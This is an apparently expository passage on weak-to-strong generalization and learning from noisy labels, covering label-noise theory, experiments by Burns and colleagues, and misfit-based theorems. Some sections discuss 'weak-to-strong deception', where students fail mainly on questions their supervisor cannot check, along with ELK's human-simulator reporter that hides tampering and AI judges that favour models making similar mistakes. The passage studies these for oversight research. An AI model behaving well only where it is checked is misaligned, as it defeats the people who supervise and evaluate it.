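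The guarantee assumes that the learner can find the candidate with the fewest disagreements. Angluin and Laird proved that this search can be intractable even for very simple rules. Language models instead learn by reducing a smooth penalty. But according to *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), Long and Servedio showed that minimising some standard penalties under purely random noise can produce a classifier little better than guessing.

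The logarithmic penalty described at the start is less of a problem if the student is flexible enough. With a label error rate η of 0.2, the average penalty is lowest when the student gives the true label a probability of 0.8, so it picks the right label but is less confident than it should be. A large network can still memorise individual mistakes, especially if it trains on the same few examples many times. "Enough data" therefore has to mean more labelled items, not more passes over the old ones.

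### When false acceptances outnumber false rejections

The lenient judge in the previous section accepted 95 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, so a single η doesn't describe its errors. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, studied noise whose rate depends on the true label. Their condition for learning is that the two error rates add up to less than 1, which means the judge has to accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. The lenient judge's error rates are 0.05 and 0.40, which add up to 0.45, so it easily meets the condition.

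But a student that predicts this judge well becomes too lenient itself. Suppose the student can tell only that an answer has a probability q of being correct. The judge will accept the answer with probability

0.95q + 0.40(1 − q) = 0.40 + 0.55q

which is above one half whenever q is above about 0.18. The student that agrees with the judge most often therefore accepts answers that have a one-in-five chance of being correct. More data won't fix this, though it does no harm on items where the student can work out the truth for certain.

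A developer who knows the two rates can correct for them. One of Natarajan and colleagues' methods gives the two labels different weights in the penalty. For the lenient judge, the penalty for failing to match an "incorrect" label should be about twice the penalty for a "correct" one (0.675 against 0.325), which moves the threshold for q back to one half. On one synthetic dataset, their methods exceeded 88 per cent accuracy with 40 per cent of the labels corrupted.

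Natarajan and colleagues tuned these settings by trying several values on held-out data. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) points out that most such corrections need the error rates. Estimating those rates requires extra assumptions, several noisy labels per item, or labels known to be correct.

### Errors that depend on the item

Some items are harder to label than others. Diochnos describes a model called Massart noise, in which each item has its own error rate, always below one half. The correct rule still fits the labels best, since most labels for each item are right. But the ranking of imperfect candidates can now change.

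Suppose half the items are easy and the supervisor mislabels 5 per cent of them, while the other half are hard and the supervisor mislabels 45 per cent. Candidate A gets 20 per cent of the easy items wrong and all the hard ones right, so its true error is 10 per cent. Candidate B gets 60 per cent of the hard items wrong and all the easy ones right, so its true error is 30 per cent. Measured against the supervisor's labels, however, A's error is 34 per cent and B's is 28 per cent. B looks better because the labels on hard items are so noisy that mistakes there add little to the measured error.

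If the labels are wrong more than half the time on some recognisable kind of item, a wrong rule can fit them better than the correct one, even when the average error rate is below half. Angluin and Laird gave an example with two items. One makes up 10 per cent of the data and is mislabelled 60 per cent of the time. The other makes up 90 per cent and is mislabelled 48 per cent of the time. The correct rule disagrees with the labels at the average error rate, 49.2 per cent. A rule that gets only the rarer item wrong disagrees with them 47.2 per cent of the time.

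In a larger example, a supervisor judges 1,000 mathematical proofs and gets 800 right. 200 of the proofs are invalid because they use induction (showing that a claim holds in a first case, and that each case implies the next) but leave out the first case. A student could learn the correct rule, which rejects these proofs. It could also learn a rule that approves them but judges all the others correctly, which has a true accuracy of 80 per cent.

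| Rule the student could learn | True accuracy | Agreement with labels if the 200 errors are scattered at random | Agreement with labels if the errors are the 200 induction proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Approves proofs with no first case | 80% | 68% | 100% |

If the errors are scattered, about 160 of the 200 induction proofs have the right label and 40 the wrong one, so the correct rule clearly fits the labels better, and with enough data the student learns it. If the supervisor instead approves all 200 induction proofs and judges everything else correctly, the faulty rule fits every label. With 100,000 proofs in the same proportions, the faulty rule would still fit every label and be 80 per cent accurate, so the extra data would only make the student more certain of it.

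The student can learn a supervisor's error even if the supervisor doesn't make it every time. Suppose the supervisor approves 60 per cent of the induction proofs, and the student can recognise these proofs but can't predict which ones the supervisor will catch. The supervisor is now 88 per cent accurate, but the rule that best fits its labels approves all 200, so the student is only 80 per cent accurate. If the supervisor instead approves 40 per cent of them, its accuracy rises by four points to 92 per cent, and the rule that fits best is the correct one, which makes the student 100 per cent accurate.

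Real students don't jump so sharply, because they have limited data, start with knowledge from pretraining, and may never find the rule that fits best. Soft labels would also help somewhat, because a prediction that these proofs have a 60 per cent chance of being valid at least indicates some uncertainty.

### Why the labels can't expose a consistent error

Even a careful developer may be unable to spot the problem by studying the labels more closely. Suppose that in another field of mathematics the first case is usually obvious, and convention lets authors omit it. A supervisor who approves such proofs is then correct. The proofs and labels could be the same in both fields, so any method that uses only them will train the same student in both, and that student will be wrong in one of them.

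Angluin and Laird's method for estimating the noise rate η also fails here. If the noise is random and one candidate is perfect, the lowest measured error among the candidates is close to η, so a learner can estimate η from the noisy labels alone. In the induction example, the lowest measured error is zero, so a developer who assumed random noise would conclude that the labels had no errors.

Diochnos presents a result by Kearns and Li that limits how accurate any learner can be when an adversary corrupts the data. Suppose one item makes up 90 per cent of the data and another makes up 10 per cent, and two possible rules disagree only about the rarer item. An adversary can replace one example in eleven, chosen at random, and always inserts a copy of the rarer item with the wrong label. After the replacements, correctly labelled copies of that item also make up one example in eleven. The learner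 therefore sees the item equally often with each label, whichever rule is true, and cannot tell which rule is correct. No learner can then guarantee an error below 10 per cent, although only about 9 per cent of the data are corrupted. With random noise, a learner can tolerate any rate below 50 per cent.

Using several supervisors helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study supervisors that predict numbers. Adding any quantity to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the labels unchanged, so disagreements between supervisors contain no information about an error they all share. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical inputs and supervisor outputs. A student trained on one supervisor's labels beats that supervisor in the first situation and does worse than it in the second. Without clean labels, no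 procedure can reliably distinguish the two situations, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

A few clean labels can reveal an error when it is common. If a reliable judge checks 20 randomly chosen proofs from the induction example, the chance that at least one lacks its first case is 98.8 per cent. If such proofs make up only 1 per cent of the data, the chance is 18 per cent. The judge must also be able to notice the missing case, which the supervisor did not.

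### Testing the difference on purpose

Burns and colleagues tested how patterns of label errors affect a student in an appendix to their weak-to-strong experiments. They ran a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family on SciQ, a set of science questions, and recorded its internal representation of each question, a long list of numbers. They then trained linear classifiers on those numbers to serve as weak supervisors and students. The supervisors could use only the first few numbers in each list and the students could use more, so a student could reproduce its supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. The researchers trained the supervisors on 10,000 correctly labeled examples, then had the supervisors label another 13,000 for the students.

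These students did not improve much on their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors' labels much more often than those labels were right, so they had copied many of the errors. They didn't copy all of them, probably because their training data were finite and the researchers mildly penalized large parameters.

For comparison, the researchers randomly flipped some of the correct labels until the full set was as accurate as the supervisors. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels themselves. The labels in both experiments were equally accurate, and only the pattern of errors differed.

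In a third version, Burns and colleagues combined the two kinds of error by adding various amounts of random noise to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 numbers. A student that could use the whole list roughly matched the accuracy of the original supervisor. The student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the theory predicts.

The first tests used linear classifiers on one dataset, which are very different from a language model that learns to judge proofs, and the researchers designed the supervisors to be as easy to copy as possible. So they ran a second set of tests on their ordinary language tasks, in which they flipped enough correct labels to match a weak model's error rate but varied which labels they flipped. They chose random items, the longest items, the shortest items, the items on which a strong model trained on correct labels was least sure, or the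 items on which it was most confidently right. The results could "vary wildly" at the same label accuracy. Students quickly learned the errors on the longest items, but they often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

In the most extreme test, the researchers stated the weak supervisor's label in a sentence added to every question. The students could then match every label, right or wrong, by reading that sentence. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002, so the students did almost no better than their supervisors.

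Whether an error is systematic depends partly on the student. If a supervisor misjudges items because of a feature the student can't detect, the errors look random to that student. Li and Cai compare two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the supervisors' largest errors follow a pattern the student can represent. A more capable student can represent more patterns, including more of its supervisor's mistakes, but it may also have better knowledge with which to counter them. Burns and colleagues conjecture that if two students are equally good at the real task, the one that is better at imitating the labels will learn less well from weak supervision.

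### Recent tests with trained models

*From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) compares the effects of a real model's labelling errors with those of random ones. Some students were trained on labels from BiomedCLIP, a model that relates medical images to text, and others on correct labels randomly flipped at the same error rate. The paper reports each student's AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored 0.08 to 0.20 lower than those trained on randomly flipped labels on tissue and skin images, but 0.027 to 0.044 higher on chest X-rays.

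So systematic errors aren't always worse than random ones. The X-ray task has 15 separate labels per image, and the error rate was 28.3 per cent. If a finding is present in 5 per cent of images, random flips at that rate would make about seven in eight of its positive labels false. A labelling model that makes most of its mistakes on borderline images could do less damage, although this is only one possible explanation.

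Khan and Misri (2026) ran a similar test with text in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They trained a small language model, Laya, to choose from a list of options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. A larger language model had written the 2,818 training examples and their labels. Trained on the unaltered labels, Laya was 86.9 per cent accurate on 1,065 new examples.

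Khan and Misri then replaced some of the training labels. Replacing 10 per cent with random wrong options had no detectable effect, while replacing 20 per cent lowered accuracy by 3.4 points and replacing 40 per cent lowered it by 8.7. In another run they replaced 20 per cent of the labels with the option that earlier models had most often confused with the right one. This reduced accuracy by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as random errors at the same rate. The trained model's average confidence also fell below its accuracy in every noisy run, as one would expect from a student that learns to allow for wrong labels.

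These errors depended on the correct option, not the individual message, so they are closer to the kind of noise Natarajan and colleagues studied than to the induction example. About 80 per cent of the labels for each option were still right, so with unlimited data the student should have been able to learn at least the clear cases. The small training set therefore probably caused some of the loss. Each noisy result also comes from a single run, and Khan and Misri used the test examples to find the confusable options, which may have exaggerated the difference.

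An independent language model also labelled the test examples, and it disagreed with the original labels 3.5 per cent of the time. In 16 of 33 disagreements about which option to choose, it picked the same confusable option that had done the most damage in training. Nobody checked which of the two models was right, but their disagreements were clearly not spread at random over the other options.

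## Which supervisor errors strong students copied in experiments

In most of the tests described so far, researchers chose which labels would be wrong. The main experiments of Burns and colleagues instead used the mistakes that small models from the GPT-4 family made when they labelled examples for larger ones. The larger models almost always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different amounts on the three kinds of task.

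| Task | PGR with very weak supervisors | Highest PGR | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets (median of 22) | above 0.2 | often above 0.5, for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | close to 0 | above 0.4, when supervisor and student are close in size | PGR falls |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | about 0.1 | almost never above 0.2 | PGR stays low |

The chess results are worse than they look in the table. The GPT-4 family's pretraining data included many chess games, all by fairly strong players, so the large models could already suggest reasonable moves. After learning from much weaker supervisors, some of these models solved fewer puzzles than they had before finetuning. PGR doesn't show this loss because it compares a student with its supervisor, not with the student's earlier ability.

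Reward modelling had the lowest scores. It is also the task closest to how developers train chat assistants, because the supervisor compares two complete responses. Burns and colleagues raised PGR on this task by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 by first training the student to predict the text of the responses, without labels showing which ones people preferred. They list the difference between the language tasks and reward modelling as an open question.

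### Signs of copying

A student can do much better than its supervisor and still repeat many of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor answers 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. The student agrees with it on 660 of those 700, and on 120 of the 300 that the supervisor got wrong. The student corrects 180 errors, repeats 120 and adds 40 of its own, so it scores 84 per cent.

This student agrees with its supervisor on 780 questions, but the supervisor was right on only 700, so at least 80 of the shared answers must be wrong. Burns and colleagues found that agreement between student and supervisor was high on all three kinds of task and at all model sizes, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

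Shared errors don't prove copying, however. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a student that would have missed the question anyway gives the same answer as a supervisor that also missed it.

The change in accuracy during training is better evidence of copying. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy on the correct labels rose at first and then fell. The fall began well before the student had gone through the training data once, so it can't have come from memorising repeated examples. It also appeared on test questions the student had never trained on. The student was apparently learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy usually rose throughout training.

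To measure the harm, Burns and colleagues stopped training when the student did best on the correct answers. In reward modelling this raised PGR by about 0.05. On the language tasks it raised PGR by 0.15 compared with the end of training, and by 0.10 compared with stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels. The researchers call this "cheating" because a developer who needs weak supervision has no correct answers to consult. Weak labels are a poor substitute because a student that copies more of their errors also matches them better. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude from theory that too much optimisation on weak labels can make a student rely on them too heavily and generalise worse.

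Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from three standard ways of restraining a model: penalising large parameters, switching off random parts of the network during training, and allowing only limited changes to each layer. When they added random noise to the weak labels, the students imitated the supervisor less closely, especially early in training, but were no more accurate in the end.

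However, larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn those errors and the researchers did not stop their training early. On yes-or-no tasks, disagreeing with a wrong answer always means giving the right one. In chess, a student can reject one wrong move and still choose another. Larger chess students also agreed less with their supervisors, but with the weakest supervisors, accuracy stayed about the same as student size increased, so some of their disagreements were not corrections.

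Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to learn from limited finetuning data. Earlier research also found that one network often fails to match another's predictions closely, even when it is large enough to do so. Adding a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers reduced the copying further.

Copying the supervisor's errors also seems to have left much of the student's useful knowledge intact. On a selection of the language tasks, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on correct labels, using only the model's internal representation of each question. The classifier was 72 per cent accurate on average with the original pretrained model and 78 per cent with a model already finetuned on weak labels. Full finetuning on correct labels reached 82 per cent. Finetuning on weak labels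 had therefore made the right answers easier to extract, although the researchers still needed correct labels to extract them.

### Predicting the truth or predicting the supervisor

A student might copy errors because it has learned to predict what its supervisor would say. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this with an imaginary vault that an AI system runs to protect a diamond. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people judge whether the predicted picture looks good. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture would still look fine.

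To forecast the picture correctly, the prediction model must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They can supply training answers only for situations simple enough for people to understand.

Two different reporters would give the same answers in those situations. A *direct translator* translates the prediction model's representation of the vault into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from seeing the video and the list of actions. If the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

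If every training answer is correct, both reporters receive the same penalty. If the people who write the answers ever make a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and gets the lower penalty. Careful labelling therefore removes one advantage of the human simulator but can't rule out that training will produce it. Christiano and colleagues say training could fail this way but don't predict that it will. They also find it plausible that a model would more naturally learn direct translation, since the prediction model already contains the information.

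A human simulator, meaning a student that predicts a person's judgement, would be harder to correct than a student that learned the faulty rule about induction in the previous section. The faulty rule leads to one kind of mistake, approving proofs with no first case, and a developer who discovers it can correct the labels. A human simulator would also reproduce the person's mistakes on new kinds of problem, including mistakes that never occurred in the training data.

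### How well small models stand in for people

Burns and colleagues warn that future models may become human simulators, copying people's mistakes more easily than their students copied those of small models. The students' pretraining had not taught them to predict small models' answers, so the encouraging trend with student size could weaken or reverse when the supervisor is a person. When the researchers made imitation trivial by stating the supervisor's label in every question, PGR fell almost to zero.

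They had also warned that the tasks may have been too familiar from pretraining, and they checked this with image models. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two networks trained on images without category labels, using a method called DINO. The researchers froze each network and trained a linear classifier on top of it with AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs, then tested it on another 10,000.

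| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Accuracy with correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Weak labels can therefore bring out an ability that a model learned without seeing examples of the task. The test isn't evidence about the human simulator, because the DINO networks had no more practice predicting AlexNet than the language models had predicting their supervisors. As in chess, the stronger network gained more points but recovered a smaller share of its performance gap.

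The small models' errors also came from limited ability, since the researchers had trained them on correct labels. People also make biased judgements. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that work on weak-to-strong generalization usually assumes clean task data, but in practice both the supervisor and the examples it labels may be systematically biased. Medical labels, for instance, may be skewed towards certain groups of patients or certain scanners. In Waterbirds, one of the study's image collections, most waterbirds appear against watery backgrounds. A supervisor can therefore do well by labelling the background, and a student given the same images can learn the same shortcut.

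Burns and colleagues suggested a direct test in which third-graders label the data for a strong model. The follow-up experiments below still used models as supervisors, so they can confirm or refine the original findings but can't settle how a student would treat a person's mistakes.

### Repeating the experiment with open models

EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, repeated the language experiments on a smaller scale. It used Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, to supervise Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion. The group tested 25 datasets, including the original 22. On four, every model was almost perfect, which left no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21.

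The basic effect therefore also occurs in models other than OpenAI's. The size of the effect is harder to compare because EleutherAI measured AUC instead of accuracy and included the confidence term in its standard training.

EleutherAI also tried to reduce copying by using the student as a new supervisor. If the student has corrected more errors than it has added, it can relabel the training data more accurately, and a fresh copy of the model can learn from those labels. Two rounds of relabelling did not consistently improve results. One likely reason is that a copy of the same model can easily learn whatever errors the student still makes. The group concludes that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the student can do on these tasks.

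Results varied widely between datasets, and modifications that helped on some hurt on others. EleutherAI argues that someone therefore has to verify each time that a student has generalised as intended, using a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision. This again requires a reliable judge, though the judge would only have to check a sample.

### Mistakes that supervisor and student share

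Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined why gains vary so much between tasks. They trained 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the original language tasks, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. Averaged over the 180 runs, accuracy was 75.1 per cent for the students before training, 79.2 per cent for their supervisors, and 82.5 per cent for the students after training. Students trained on correct labels instead reached 86.3 per cent.

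The researchers then sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and this ceiling model answered correctly. The trained student was right on 71.9 per cent of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right. On yes-or-no questions, the student repeated the supervisor's error on the other 28.1 per cent, which the same model could have got right with better labels.

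On average, the supervisor gets about 208 of every 1,000 test questions wrong. The ceiling model also misses about 108 of those, so correct labels would not have helped the student with them. Of the remaining 100 or so, the student corrects about 72 and repeats about 28. Some of the 28 are probably ordinary mistakes unrelated to the supervisor. But Goel and colleagues trained with the confidence term, which discourages copying, so plain training might have left more errors in place.

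The students also seem to have learned something from the supervisors. They were right 42.2 per cent of the time on questions that the supervisor answered correctly and the ceiling model did not. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that the supervisor had and the student lacked. Chance may explain part of the result, since two training runs of the same model rarely miss exactly the same questions, and a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

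If students learn from the differences, supervisors whose mistakes resemble the student's own should be less useful. To test this, Goel and colleagues needed a measure of similarity that accurate models don't score highly on just because both are usually right. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two unrelated models that are each 80 per cent accurate on yes-or-no questions would agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If two models with that accuracy agree 84 per cent of the time, their similarity is the extra agreement divided by the most extra agreement possible, (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. The full version of the measure uses each model's probabilities instead of its final answers.

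The more similar the supervisor was to the untrained student, the less the student improved. The correlation was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues allowed for the difference in accuracy between the two models, so similarity accounts for only about 12 per cent of the remaining variation between tasks. They stress that they have not shown causation, which would require a way to make models less similar without making them less capable. The result fits Li and Cai's argument that a supervisor's accuracy alone doesn't determine how useful its labels are to a particular student.

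In a separate experiment, nine models judged whether other models' free-text answers were correct, without access to an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, and it remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the answering model's accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model right 67 per cent of the time, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51 to 41 per cent. A judge that shares the answering model's misconception accepts the wrong answer as correct.

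This problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers and after correcting for accuracy. If this continues, a better supervisor model will make fewer errors, but a larger share of them may be errors the student also makes.

### Errors where the supervisor can't see them

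A student can also go wrong in ways it didn't copy from its supervisor. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested for "weak-to-strong deception", in which a student behaves well on questions its supervisor understands and badly on the rest.

The supervisor had to teach a student to prefer harmless responses to harmful ones. Yang and colleagues used GPT-2 models, OPT models of up to 6.7 billion parameters and later Mistral 7B. They trained every student on 4,000 comparisons that the supervisor had labelled, and gave some students a second objective that conflicted with harmlessness. In one version, they rewarded the student for favouring the harmful response. In a more realistic version, they trained it on another 4,000 comparisons that favoured helpful responses.

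The conflicting objective made the students get some questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right. The researchers' deception score is the share of these new errors that fell on questions known to the strong model but not to the weak one. They counted a question as known to a model if the model, after training on correct labels, gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.75.

In the reward modelling experiments, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, mainly when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2 model. Scores rose as the student became more capable or the supervisor less capable. Some students with a conflicting objective were still more accurate overall than their supervisors, so a positive PGR would not have revealed the problem. A supervisor that checked only the questions it understood would also have missed these errors.

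Yang and colleagues treat any score above zero as a sign of deception, which is a low threshold. Random errors could also produce a positive score, because some would fall on questions that only the strong model knows, and a more capable student knows more of these. When the researchers checked this with the largest GPT-2 model as supervisor, the score rose faster than the share of such questions, so a larger share alone doesn't explain the increase.

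The results have a simpler explanation than the one they infer, that stronger models are more prone to deceive. When a supervisor is unsure of a question, its label is near one half, and the student's penalty rises little if it departs from that label. If the supervisor gives the harmless response a probability of 0.6, a student that moves from 0.6 to 0.4 adds only about 0.08 to its penalty. If the supervisor gives it 0.95, a student that moves from 0.95 to 0.4 adds about 0.70. Training with two objectives will therefore tend to sacrifice the questions on which the supervisor is unsure, even if the student has no intention to deceive and no representation of what its supervisor knows.

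Two further results complicate this explanation but do not rule it out. The effect also appeared when students saw only which response the supervisor preferred, without probabilities. But those labels would still be wrong more often where the supervisor was unsure, so the student would have less consistent evidence there. Yang and colleagues also tried training only on labels that were correct and confident, and the scores did not improve. But this filtering removes all the labels on the questions where the problem occurs, which leaves even less to counteract the second objective.

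The researchers found a similar pattern without a second objective, but they call it ambiguous because a student trained on weak labels naturally does worse where those labels are wrong. They could not distinguish that from deception.

Yang and colleagues partly remedied this with bootstrapping, in which the weak model trains a medium-sized model, which then trains the strong one. This lowered the scores consistently, but not to zero. Burns and colleagues had used bootstrapping earlier. It clearly improved PGR in chess, where large gaps between supervisor and student were most harmful, but made little difference on the language tasks and none in reward modelling.

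## When theory predicts that a student will outdo its supervisor

Most mathematical explanations of weak-to-strong generalization share the idea that a student improves on its supervisor when it can't reproduce the supervisor's errors. Suppose a teacher marks handwritten essays, and a model learns to predict the marks from typed copies. The teacher gives long essays 1 point too many and short essays 1 point too few, and also adds 2 points for neat handwriting and takes off 2 for untidy handwriting. Half the essays are long and half are short, and half of each group is neatly written.

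The model can learn the length error because the typed text shows how long each essay is. It can't learn the handwriting error, because neat and untidy essays look the same once typed. The best it can do is predict the average mark for essays with the same text, and the handwriting error cancels out in that average. The teacher's mean squared error is 1² + 2² = 5, while the model's is 1, because the model inherits only the part of the error that it can represent.

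### Misfit and gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a theorem. Their central quantity is the *misfit*, the disagreement that remains between the trained student and the weak labels. For numerical predictions they measure it as the mean squared difference, which is 4 in the essay example. The theorem is

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

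so the student gains at least as much as the misfit. In the example it gains exactly 4.

The theorem requires squared error and a student that finds the best possible fit to the weak labels over all inputs, not only over a sample. The functions that the student can learn must form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Freezing a pretrained model and training only a final linear layer meets this condition. The true function must also be in the set, but the supervisor can make any kind of error.

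The proof treats every function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the mean squared difference between the functions. The functions the student can learn form a convex region that contains the true function, and the supervisor is usually a point outside that region. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor.

The line from the student to the supervisor and the line from the student to the truth must meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a short step from the student towards the truth would also move closer to the supervisor. The region is convex, so that step would stay inside it, and the student would not be at the nearest point to the supervisor. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the side opposite the angle is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides. Here the opposite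 side runs from the supervisor to the truth, so the supervisor's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit.

Charikar and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data, properties of molecules, essay scores and French reviews of public services. They trained linear layers on frozen networks, and the gain was usually close to the misfit. A second theorem allows for finite data and for a true function slightly outside the student's set, but it adds error terms. In the molecular tests, those terms were too large to ignore. On the Lipop dataset, the first theorem's limit on the student's error, which is the supervisor's error minus the misfit, ranged from 0.90 to 1.20 across eight supervisors. The student's error exceeded the limit every time, at 1.07 to 1.24. On another dataset, ESOL, the limit was negative for some supervisors, although a squared error cannot be negative.

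The limit was still useful for choosing between supervisors. On Lipop and ESOL, the supervisor with the lowest limit also produced the best student. On a third dataset, FreeSolv, the lowest-limit supervisor's student had an error of 5.0, while the best student had an error of 3.8. However, a developer needs some correct labels to measure the supervisor's true error and calculate the limit.

A large misfit also isn't enough to show that the student outdid its supervisor. When Charikar and colleagues reversed the roles and had the network with the better representation supervise the other, the student did worse than its supervisor by about the size of the misfit. The better network wasn't always the larger one, since a two-layer network learned a better representation than an eight-layer network when there was little pretraining data.

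Language models usually learn from labels through a logarithmic penalty instead of squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to that penalty. It also replaces the convex set with weighted combinations of k student models, which adds an error term that shrinks as k grows. This brings the theory closer to practice, although developers normally finetune one model rather than a weighted combination of many.

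### When the student can't represent the whole truth

Suppose the correct mark also depends on a diagram, which the typed copies leave out. Even a model trained on correct marks would now make errors. Let A be its mean squared error, and suppose A is 2. Li and Cai give exact formulas for a student that finds the best linear combination of fixed features:

student's error = A + inherited error

gain = discarded error − A

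In the essay example, the student's error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is 2 less than the teacher's. If we swap the sizes of the teacher's two errors, so that length changes the mark by 2 points and handwriting by 1, the teacher's error is still 5, but the student's is 2 + 4 = 6, worse than the teacher's. Li and Cai's earlier example of students with errors of 3 and 6 uses these values.

Misfit predicts the student's gain poorly here. If handwriting is unrelated to the quality of the diagram, the student gains 2 when the misfit is 6 but loses 1 when the misfit is 3. Misfit includes both the errors that the student discarded and the correct information about diagrams that it failed to learn.

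With a teacher's error of 5 and A equal to 2, the student's error could be anywhere from 2 to 7, depending on how much of the teacher's error it inherits. A developer who picks the most accurate teacher may therefore pick the wrong one. One teacher might ignore handwriting but misjudge length by 2 points, while another misjudges length by 1 point and handwriting by 3. The first teacher is more accurate, with an error of 4 compared with 10, but its student has an error of 6, twice that of the second teacher's student.

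The same problem affects developers who average several supervisors and give the accurate ones more weight. Li and Cai prove that the resulting student's error above A can exceed the best student's by any factor. In one of their simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors favoured no particular direction and 0.34 when they had more structure. They used only synthetic data and do not establish how often accuracy is a misleading guide in practice.

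### A limit on the gain

Charikar and colleagues' theorem sets a minimum gain, and Yao and colleagues derive a maximum. They study classifiers trained with the logarithmic penalty, and measure misfit as the student's average penalty on the supervisor's soft labels minus the lowest penalty that any student could achieve. As long as every predicted probability is above zero,

| student's error − supervisor's error | ≤ C × √misfit

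where C is a positive constant. The bound limits losses as well as gains.

Under squared error, a small misfit limits how much the student can improve on its supervisor, because error and misfit are both squared distances. If the supervisor's error is 5, the supervisor is about 2.24 from the truth. A misfit of 0.05 puts the student about 0.22 from the supervisor, so the student is at least 2.01 from the truth. Its error is therefore at least 4.05, and its gain is at most 0.95. The earlier assumptions guarantee a gain of only 0.05.

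The training objective is to minimize the misfit, which also tends to reduce the gain. Yao and colleagues conclude that this objective probably limits how far a student can improve on its supervisor.

They prove a similar result for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 2, the student's calibration error can differ from the supervisor's by at most 2√(1 − e^(−misfit)). A misfit of 0.01 allows a difference of 0.20. The two smallest supervisors in their experiments had calibration errors of only about 0.08 and 0.10, so a student could be much worse calibrated than its supervisor without violating the bound. If the misfit is close to zero, the student reproduces both the supervisor's labels and its overconfidence or underconfidence.

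### Giving similar inputs the same answer

A student may also correct its supervisor's errors because it treats similar inputs alike. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) illustrates this with film reviews and a crude supervisor. The supervisor labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and gives no label if the counts are equal.

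A student that only counts words can match every label by relying on those two words, but it then repeats all the supervisor's errors and has no basis for classifying the unlabelled reviews. Matching every label is harder for a student that represents the meaning of a review. Rewriting "the villain is incredible" without the word "incredible" barely changes the meaning, so this student will tend to give both versions the same answer.

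Lang and colleagues make this precise with a condition called *expansion*. Take all the inputs that truly belong to one class, such as negative reviews, and that the supervisor has labelled. Let α be the share with the wrong label, which must be below one half. Each input has neighbours, for example its paraphrases. For a set U of correctly labelled inputs, let N(U) be the set of all their neighbours. Expansion with constant c means that

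share of the wrongly labelled inputs in N(U) > c × share of the correctly labelled inputs in U

for every U above a minimum size q. The condition only has to hold for sets that some possible student would answer correctly and consistently. If c is 0.8 and U contains 60 per cent of the correctly labelled reviews, then paraphrases of U must include more than 48 per cent of the wrongly labelled ones. A student that answers the reviews in U correctly, and gives their paraphrases the same answers, will then contradict many of the supervisor's wrong labels.

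This leads to a limit on the student's true error within the class:

true error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 3c/2) + (2α / (1 − 2α)) × share of inconsistent inputs

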